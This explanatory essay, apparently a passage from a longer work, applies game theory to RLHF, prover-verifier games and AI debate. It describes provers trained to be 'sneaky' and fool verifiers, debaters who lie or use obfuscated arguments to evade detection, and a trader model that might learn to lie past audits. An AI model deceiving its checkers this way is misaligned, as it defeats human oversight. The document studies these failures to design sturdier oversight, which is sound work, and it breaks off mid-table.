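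If developers freeze the reward model after one pass, the policy is the only learner, so training is not a two-player game. Training can still produce a bad policy, because the reward model may score it as high as a good one or higher.

### Refitting the reward model on the policy's own answers

When developers alternate between fitting a reward model to human comparisons of the policy's answers and training the policy on the model's scores, those scores depend on which answers the policy produced. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this dependence remains even with unlimited data, because a score is an implicit comparison with the other answers in the training set. Training stops changing the two models once the policy is optimal for the scores and the scores fit comparisons of that policy's answers. More than one pair of policy and reward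 model can meet these conditions.

Suppose a model answers health questions with either a plain answer, which states a conclusion, or a sourced answer, which also names the evidence for it. People prefer sourced answers 80 percent of the time, so an accurate reward model would score them 1.39 points higher. But the model rarely wrote sourced answers at the start, and the few in the first batch happened to be poor, so the first reward model scores sourced answers 1 point lower than plain ones.

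The policy learns to give only plain answers. In the next round, people compare plain answers only with each other, so any score for sourced answers fits the new data equally well. If developers update the old reward model on this data, they have no reason to change that score, and training settles on plain answers even though they are worse. If the first few sourced answers had been good, training would have settled on sourced answers instead.

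Economists call the first of these resting points a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about what would happen otherwise may be wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never come up.

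In the example, the players are the policy and the people who compare its answers, and the reward model's scores serve as the policy's beliefs. People prefer sourced answers, so giving only plain ones is not a Nash equilibrium. It is still a self-confirming equilibrium, because the policy never writes a sourced answer that would expose the error in the scores. The buyers who lied in every late round of Aghion and colleagues' experiment similarly never saw how sellers treated an honest announcement. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs of this kind "superstitions".

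We can also treat the reward model as a player whose payoff is how well it predicts the comparisons in its training data. The bad resting point is then a Nash equilibrium, because no other scores would predict comparisons between plain answers any better. The wrong score is weakly dominated, because an accurate score would predict better only if the policy tried both styles.

### What exploration repairs

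*Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of how players learn in games, describes when this trap arises. If players see one another's complete strategies after each round, fairly simple learning rules can settle only at Nash equilibria. If players see only what the others did, learning can also settle at other points. Here, people's complete strategy would include their verdict on every answer the policy might have written, and no developer can collect all those verdicts.

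Exploration supplies some of the missing human judgments. Suppose the policy has to write 1 percent of its answers in the sourced style. If it answers each of 10,000 prompts twice, about 198 pairs will contain one answer of each style, and people will prefer the sourced answer in about 158 of them, which is plenty to correct the score. If the policy uses the sourced style only once in 10,000 answers, there will be only two mixed pairs on average.

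The KL penalty provides some exploration automatically. With a penalty of strength β and a reference policy μ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to μ(y) × e^(r(y)/β). This probability is positive whenever μ(y) is, but it can be tiny. If the reference policy writes 1 percent of its answers in the sourced style and the reward model scores that style 1 point too low relative to plain answers, a strong penalty (β = 1) leaves about 74 mixed pairs in 10,000, while a weaker one (β = 0.1) leaves about one in a million. Unlimited data would eventually correct the score in either case, but with a realistic number of comparisons, the weaker penalty leaves the bad resting point in place.

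Exploration corrects the reward model's errors only on answers the policy can already produce. If the policy's first attempts at sourced answers cite studies that don't exist, people will reject them, and the reward model will correctly learn to give bad sourced answers a low score. Training then gives the policy no incentive to keep practicing sourced answers until it gets good at them. Developers can add sourced answers written by human experts to the comparisons, so that the reward model learns to score good ones highly. Neither exploration nor expert answers help if people misjudge the answers they see.

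### Preference learning as a game between two policies

The refitted loop may also never settle, because people's combined preferences can form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three types of people. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, answer 2 beats answer 1 two times in three, and answer 3 beats 2 and answer 1 beats 3 by the same margin. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, even though no one's individual preferences are inconsistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this the decisive disadvantage of score-based models of preference, which assume that such cycles don't occur.

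Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. They define a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, and the second player's is 1 minus that probability, so the game is constant-sum. In equilibrium, neither policy can be beaten more than half the time.

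Suppose 30 percent of people are of the first type and 35 percent are of each of the other two types. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 35 percent each and answer 3 with probability 30 percent. A reward model trained on all three pairs equally would score answer 1 slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximizes that score would give only answer 1. If the first type became slightly more common than the others, the same method would produce a policy that gives only answer 2, while the equilibrium would change only slightly.

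This game can still have many equilibria. If people treat two answers as equals in every comparison and prefer both to anything else, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues get a unique one by adding the KL penalty to the game. With μ as the reference policy and τ as the strength of the penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. If a constant-sum game has two equilibria, pairing one player's policy from the first with the other player's policy from the second also gives an equilibrium. A player with two different equilibrium policies would therefore have two best responses to the same opponent. But the average of two different policies always has a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties, so it would do better than either policy. Each opponent policy therefore has exactly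 one best response, and there can be only one equilibrium.

When people like two answers equally well, the penalty determines how often the equilibrium policy gives each one. If the reference policy, which is the developer's starting model, gives one answer nine times as often as the other, the equilibrium policy does too.

A unique equilibrium can also favor wrong answers if people prefer them. Suppose a question has one correct answer and one that is wrong but reassuring, and people prefer the reassuring one 70 percent of the time. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and τ is 0.1. In the unique equilibrium, the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones is e^((0.7 − 0.5)/0.1) = e², or about 7.4, so the policy gives the wrong answer 88 percent of the time. If people can't tell which answer is correct, their preferences would be the same whichever one was correct, and so would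 the game and its equilibrium. The same problem arises with graders who want only reward, but here people's mistakes are built into the game's rules.

A preference model is less sensitive than a reward model to how often the policy produces each answer. Munos and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, its prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer one answer to the other, however often that pair occurs in the data. This holds only for pairs that occur. If nobody compares a sourced answer with a plain one, the data don't determine the model's prediction for that pair. Even if the game defined by the model's predictions has a unique equilibrium, that equilibrium can be the same bad one as before.

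Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which improves the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. When the algorithm can set the probability of every answer separately, they prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. It applies to the latest policy, whereas many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and their latest policy may keep circling it.

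Munos and colleagues also trained summarization models and had PaLM 2 Large, a large language model, compare the summaries. Against a standard reward-model baseline, the best Nash-MD version won 59.8 percent of comparisons, pure self-play won 48.9 percent, and a policy trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8 percent. The researchers caution that the methods relied on different learned models, so the results don't show that one method is better.

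*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the more realistic case in which a policy's parameters affect many answers at once. It proves that a simple self-play method converges with high probability but also finds a possible source of instability. To address this, it proposes embedding the updates in a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier games that each penalize large moves away from the current policy. This makes the equilibrium easier to reach but doesn't change the preferences that define it.

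### When talk is cheap

Developers can also ask the policy to argue for its answer, which may help a judge that couldn't work out the answer alone. This works only if false claims are harder to argue for than true ones. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the receiver can't verify them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Suppose an AI reviewer knows the quality of a report, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A manager wants to give the report a score equal to its quality, while the reviewer wants the score to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual score and the score they want. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the manager believed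 every number the reviewer sent, the reviewer would add 0.1 to each.

In equilibrium, the reviewer can still convey some information by reporting only whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The manager responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the quality is exactly 0.3, the reviewer wants a score of 0.4 and is indifferent between the two. It prefers the lower score when the quality is below 0.3 and the higher score when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.1, no equilibrium can distinguish more than two ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, none conveys any information.

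But there is another equilibrium, in which the reviewer's messages are unrelated to the quality and the manager ignores them and gives every report 0.5. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every cheap-talk game has one. Both players would be better off with two ranges, but neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the reviewer's messages contain no information for the manager to use, and the manager would ignore informative messages.

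Babbling is the only possibility if the sender always wants the same decision. Suppose the reviewer earns a reward whenever the manager approves the report, whatever its quality. If one message made approval more likely than another, the reviewer would send it for every report, and the manager would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, where the messages a sender can use depend on the truth. For example, a reviewer can claim that any program works, but can show a failing test only if one exists.

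### How the order of moves removes the babbling equilibrium

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tried to train models to discover checkable messages. A powerful *prover* is rewarded when a weaker *verifier* answers "yes", whether or not that is correct, and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The verifier's method is complete if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is "no".

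In a simplified version of one of their tasks, half the images contain a small blue plus sign. The verifier can look at only one small region of the image, and the prover sends it a location to look at. The verifier then outputs the probability that the image contains a plus. Its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −ln of the probability the verifier gave to "yes".

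A verifier that checks the location the prover points to reports 99 percent if it finds a plus there and 1 percent if it doesn't. A verifier that ignores the prover always reports 50 percent. A helpful prover points to the plus if there is one, and an unhelpful prover always points to a corner that never contains it. The table lists the average losses, with the prover's first. Lower is better.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier ignores the prover |
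|---|---|---|
| Prover points to the plus | 2.31, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Prover points to the corner | 4.61, 2.31 | 0.69, 0.69 |

If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, it is a Nash equilibrium for the prover to point to the plus and the verifier to check. It is also an equilibrium for the prover to point to the corner and the verifier to ignore it. In this second equilibrium, a verifier that started checking would raise its loss from 0.69 to 2.31, and a prover that started pointing to the plus would gain nothing.

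If the prover commits first, the result is worse. A helpful prover leads the verifier to check, and the prover's average loss is then 2.31 because the verifier firmly rejects half the images. If the prover is unhelpful, the verifier states 50 percent every time and the prover's loss is only 0.69, so the prover chooses to be uninformative. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying the truth in noise.

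If the verifier commits first, it chooses to check, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Checking leads to a helpful prover and a loss of 0.01, while ignoring the prover leads to a loss of 0.69.

Anil and colleagues prove this for a general class of problems in which a complete and sound verifier is available. They compare eight orders of play, which also differ in when the players see the image. Every equilibrium is complete and sound only if the verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the image. If the verifier sees the image first, it can just output the right answer for that image and learn nothing about checking. In the terms of implementation theory, the verifier-first game achieves full implementation for a solution concept in which one player can commit.

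*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this guarantee depends on restrictions on the players. In Anil and colleagues' model, the prover sends a single message without randomizing, and the verifier mixes a set of fixed decision rules. When these restrictions are relaxed, there are problems where a verifier-first equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

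They restore the match by letting the two exchange several messages and by judging them on their worst case instead of their average. A verifier that judges 99.9 percent of programs correctly can still be wrong every time about one rare kind. Such a verifier would fail their validity condition, which limits the error on every input.

### Making the verifier move first in training

Developers can approximate a verifier that commits to its strategy first by training the prover until it has nearly found its best response before each small change to the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a version in which the prover learns much faster than the verifier and the verifier's updates account for the prover's reaction. The full calculation takes too much compute for large models, and even with it, the guarantee covers only equilibria close to where training starts.

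Anil and colleagues instead searched for a Nash equilibrium by alternating ordinary updates to the prover and verifier, then tested whether the result was also an equilibrium when the verifier moves first. In one test, they froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover against it. In another, they optimized the messages directly. High accuracy during training would not have been enough to show this, because a verifier can learn to recognize false claims by a quirk of the prover's style, without checking anything.

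On a small signaling task and the image task, the frozen verifier resisted both attacks almost perfectly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted false claims every time, because it had only learned to rely on a prover that shared its goal.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They prompted one model, the prover, to be either helpful or "sneaky", and rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that did so. In each round, they trained a fresh verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, then trained a fresh prover against the frozen verifier.

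Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. In separate attacks, after the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood 8,000 training steps from every attacker. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

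The reward formula also affected training. One version gave a solution the verifier's score if it fitted the prover's role and a fixed penalty if it didn't. This version meets the conditions of the theorem about verifier-first equilibria, but it trained less well, and the sneaky prover's task didn't consistently get harder over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. A version that departed from the theorem worked better. It gave a flat penalty to any solution less convincing than average, which pushed both roles toward solutions the verifier already scored as convincing.

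People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge as training went on, even with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. In a pilot study with some design flaws, they became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. The helpful prover was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to get the right answer.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by splitting the prover's job. They first train a solver for accuracy and freeze it, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee prove that in a verifier-first equilibrium, the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier accepts the translator's solutions exactly when the answer is correct.

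Kim and Lee tested this with older, small models, using Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent. A prover trained in the ordinary way reached only 22.3 percent, perhaps partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Their equilibrium also doesn't make the solver more accurate. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to write a solution that supports the wrong answer, and the verifier can only reject it.

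Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers to judge whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocols with one and two provers improved accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone.

The verifier trained alone got stuck in a bad equilibrium much like that of the plain and sourced answers, as did the verifier in a version where two provers debated. Both started out rejecting too many programs. Training kept only the examples the verifier had judged correctly, and for a verifier that rejects too often, most of those are rejections. Half the programs work. If the verifier accepts 20 percent of those and rejects 95 percent of the buggy ones, only 17 percent of the examples it trains on are acceptances, so it learns to reject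 even more. Hammond and Adam-Day reduced the problem by replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer and gradually changing the share they replaced during training. This improved the worst-case performance of every protocol they tested.

### Audits between two prompted models

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, study arguments that a receiver can only partly check. A "trader" proposes a financial transaction, and a "risk manager" approves or rejects it. Both are prompted GPT-4.1 models, with no further training. The trader can attach four claims in a fixed format, such as the transaction's purpose and whether the risk is within the limit, and a short explanation. With probability q, the risk manager audits the proposal by comparing some or all of these claims with the truth.

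About half the proposals complied with the limits but came close to them. When the trader attached claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of these borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9 percent with no audits and none when it audited everything. Each condition had five runs of 200 proposals.

Much of this gap comes from the experiment's rules, which require the risk manager to reject any borderline proposal without checkable claims. In prover-verifier terms, the researchers committed the verifier to a policy before play began. This removes the babbling equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the two models would have left it on their own. The experiment also had no condition with only free-form explanations, so we can't tell how much the fixed format contributed.

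Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that random audits deter lying. In their model, a trader gains V if the risk manager approves a bad proposal and loses L if an audit catches it. If honest and dishonest reports take the same effort to write, lying has no expected benefit once the probability of detection reaches V / (V + L). They audited 30 percent of proposals in all three conditions, so the probability of detection was at most 0.3.

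| Condition | Gain V | Loss L | Detection needed | Average gain from lying | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

The average gains assume that every audit catches a lie. Even under that assumption, lying would have increased the trader's average payoff in the first two conditions, yet bad approvals were almost as rare there as under strict punishment. Deterrence therefore can't explain the low rate in those conditions, at least for a trader that maximizes its payoff. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to lie, or may not have worked out that lying would increase its payoff. A model trained on the trader's reward over many rounds could discover that it does.

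*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. The resulting limit on accepting false claims holds for every strategy the model might use, so it doesn't depend on the model's incentives or on which equilibrium the model has learned.

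Suppose a model claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. The reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones, v, and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less work than multiplying A and B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a false claim passes five independent checks with a probability of at most 1 in 32. But each extra check gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 99 percent of the time, a true claim passes all five with a probability of about 95 percent. This protection is available only where someone can design a check with a known error rate, which is possible for few of the questions that people ask language models.

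## Debate: what each protocol guarantees about its equilibria

Debate is a way to check answers when nobody can design a reliable test in advance. It uses a second AI system whose reward encourages it to find errors. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater tries to maximize the probability that the human judge picks it as the winner.

One example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument out of all the possible arguments about every destination. Whether this leads to the truth depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

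### What zero-sum rewards settle

Suppose Alice answers a question and Bob argues that she is wrong. Bob can look for errors or object without looking. If he looks, he exposes any incorrect answer. If he doesn't, the judge sides with Alice. The table gives Alice's probability of winning.

| | Bob looks for errors | Bob objects without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Alice answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

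The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v if the players may randomize. Alice has a strategy that earns her at least v on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that limits her average to at most v whatever she does. In the example v is 1, because Alice can always win by answering correctly.

Alice therefore earns exactly v in every equilibrium. If she earned less, she would gain by switching to the strategy that guarantees v. If she earned more, Bob would gain by switching to the strategy that holds her to v.

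Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. In an equilibrium Bob can't push Alice below v, so her strategy gets her at least v against anything he might do. His strategy keeps her from getting more than v, whatever she does. If we take Alice's strategy from one equilibrium and Bob's from another, she therefore still gets v, and neither can gain by switching. This wasn't true of the two graders rewarded for agreement. It is an equilibrium for both to approve everything or for both to reject everything, but if one approves everything and the other rejects everything, neither gets any reward.

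However, v measures how often Alice wins, not how often she is right. Suppose both debaters choose their own answers, and an honest debater beats a liar with probability w. If both are honest or both lie, each wins half the time. If w is 0.7, honesty is the better choice whatever the other debater does. If w is 0.3, perhaps because the judge shares a popular misconception, lying is better. The value is one half in both cases, so a developer who sees only the win rates can't tell whether honesty or lying is the better choice.

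Irving and colleagues measured this kind of judge error with images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did 59.4 percent of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing six pixels in total, using a search program to find strong moves. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. On the rest, an agent trained to win would learn to lie. The liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 especially easily, probably because the players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

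The value also does little to constrain how the losing side plays. Once Alice always answers correctly, Bob loses whatever he does, so never looking for errors is an equilibrium strategy for him. The answers are still correct, but Alice would lose nothing by starting to lie, so training could drift away from honesty. The value doesn't constrain parts of the transcript that don't affect the verdict, either. If ten arguments would all persuade the judge of a correct answer, Alice can choose among them for other reasons.

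### From a winning strategy to every equilibrium

To show that every equilibrium is good, it helps to find a strategy that works against every opponent. Suppose the honest side has a strategy that wins with probability at least p, whatever the other side does. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Take any equilibrium, and suppose that the honest side wins with a probability below p.
2. The honest side could switch to its winning strategy while the opponent changed nothing, and would then win with probability at least p.
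3. That is a gain from changing strategy alone, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium after all.

When Alice chooses which answer to defend, we need both completeness (she can win by answering correctly) and soundness (Bob can expose an incorrect answer with probability at least s > 0). Suppose a correct answer always wins, and that in some equilibrium Alice answers incorrectly with probability q. Alice must win every time in this equilibrium, because otherwise she would do better by answering correctly. Bob therefore never wins, but he could switch to his exposing strategy and win with probability at least q × s. Neither player can gain by switching strategies in an equilibrium, so q must be zero. This means Alice answers correctly in every equilibrium, which is full implementation.

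The argument extends to approximate equilibria. If neither player can gain more than α by switching, Alice wins with probability at least 1 − α. Bob then wins with probability at most α, and switching could raise this to at most 2α, so q, the probability that Alice answers incorrectly, is at most 2α/s. With α = 0.01 and s = 0.5, Alice answers incorrectly at most 4 percent of the time. With the same α and s = 0.001, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no useful limit. A protocol that rarely catches lies can therefore guarantee correct answers in every exact equilibrium and still allow bad approximate equilibria.

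*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which the researchers told the judge to assume that at least one debater was honest. A similar argument covers debates between two liars. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater facing a liar can always gain by being honest, so two liars are never in equilibrium. This holds however the judge rules on two liars, although the researchers had not settled how such rulings might affect training.

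### The original protocol and obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The judge needs only a reasonable amount of time.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. They repeat this with that half. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

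The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. Barnes and colleagues describe what can happen without this assumption. Suppose both debaters know the correct total but can only estimate the count in each half. Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly between the halves. Bob knows she is lying but not where, so he picks a half at random. The excess in that half averages 4. After ten such choices, the excess averages less than 0.01, and the debaters will probably finish on a small range that Alice counted correctly.

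In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it with the computing power available. The honest debater has a winning strategy, but this doesn't guarantee that honesty wins in every equilibrium, because no realistic debater can carry out that strategy. Among the strategies that debaters can carry out, lying may be the equilibrium.

The OpenAI experiments also ran into ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. A dishonest debater could switch between these meanings to defend whichever point was under attack. The researchers therefore let each debater question earlier copies of the opponent, which could not communicate with later ones. A debater who changed definitions then risked contradicting an earlier copy. If the debaters have unlimited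 computing power, this cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. It doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw in an argument is.

### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided obfuscation in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob may stop her at any step, and the judge examines only the step in dispute. Bob can find an error by rechecking the steps one at a time, which is never harder than working through the argument itself.

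*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a version of debate for human judgments that vary at random. Alice reports the probability of each step's result, and Bob stops her if his own estimate differs too much. The verifier then settles the dispute by sampling judgments about that step. When Alice's claim is true, she has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever Bob does. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the constants in the proof put it in the tens of millions, far too many for a human judge.

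Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. The AI would have to document every part of the code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

### Letting the critic be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which brings back recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes, then a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier ones and she has correctly predicted the direction of the error. She then picks a sub-claim to break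 down further. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. In the original protocol, Bob would have to choose a range at random, again and again, and would almost certainly lose.

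In the new protocol, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Alice's overall claim then has probability zero, as he said at the start, while each range has a 90 percent probability of containing no factors. If Alice picks one range, Bob divides the remaining 10 percent among ten smaller ranges, and his probabilities stay consistent. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she can't tell where he is wrong and gets almost no reward.

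But this defense works just as well against a true claim. If the number were prime, a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities, and an honest Alice would struggle to show that he was wrong. She therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. The argument from ten ranges has ρ = 10, because a factor in any one range refutes it. In the programming example, Alice would supply enough tests that the conclusion would still hold if any one of them were in doubt.

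The protocol multiplies the available reward by ρ in each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob late than she could have lost earlier. With d rounds of decomposition, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob needing only moderately more computing power can limit her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so wrong answers lower her payoff.

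They derive from these two bounds that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits first. The conditions are strict. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, the guarantee that she is right more than 90 percent of the time requires the debaters to be within 0.00008 of equilibrium, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. It also requires her to have stable arguments that she can defend for at least 99.99 percent of the questions.

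Alice has to commit first because Bob's successful reply depends on her strategy. The proof constructs this reply by correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can run that procedure, because it needs the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find him.

The same two bounds cover Nash equilibria in which neither debater randomizes between strategies. Alice could switch to honesty, and Bob could switch to his best reply, so her payoff must satisfy both bounds. If Alice randomizes between several strategies, though, the theorem gives Bob a reply to each one but no single reply to the mixture. The minimax theorem, which makes the order of commitment irrelevant when players can mix freely, doesn't solve this problem, because the debaters must choose from limited sets of strategies.

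Unlike the graders' rewards, Alice's payoff gives some evidence of her accuracy. Graders that approve everything earn full reward, but Alice can't earn the honest payoff by lying as long as Bob is close to his best reply. A developer who has checked that he is can therefore look for a bad equilibrium in the rewards.

The guarantee covers an average over questions, so Alice could still always be wrong about some rare type of question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

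### Choosing sub-claims by how much they matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol and a guarantee for each individual question. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims, but she also states whether each one is true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter most, and the debate continues with that one. A human judge checks the last claim.

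Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are sound and support it. She says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are flawed, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a false sub-claim.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false sub-claim is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Alice would lose for making such a sensitive argument, even if it were correct.

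Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, we give each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, we can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round up to 4 in their general calculation for a two-thirds majority. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the sensitivity is at most ρ, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

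Suppose the debate goes three levels deep, with 99 sub-claims and a sensitivity of 4 at each level. If Alice's original answer is false, one run catches her with probability at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs, with one judgment each, are therefore enough to catch a false answer 95 percent of the time, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments. The proof for prover-estimator debate works poorly for an argument this wide, because its bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q sub-claims, which is about 10⁸⁹ for 99 sub-claims.

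An honest Alice always wins if she can find arguments with low enough sensitivity and correctly answer every sub-claim in them. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This holds exactly for Alice when she has such an argument, because no strategy can do better than always winning. For Bob it holds only approximately and depends on repeating the protocol. In a single run, a Bob who knew which paper was flawed would do better by choosing it than by picking at random. But his honest strategy works against every Alice, so the argument that extends the guarantee to all equilibria applies directly.

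The theorem treats human judgment as the truth, an assumption that matters when the debate is repeated. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1 true claim in 100, independently each time. If one rejection is enough to defeat Alice, an honest Alice would lose about 85 percent of the time over 190 runs. In training, she would still have a reason to be honest, because she would lose a single run about 1 percent of the time with a true answer and 2.5 percent with a false one. A developer who wants a verdict on one question would have to compare rejection rates over many more runs, and even that doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

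The table compares the protocols.

| Protocol | Computing power for honest play | What the theorem guarantees | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
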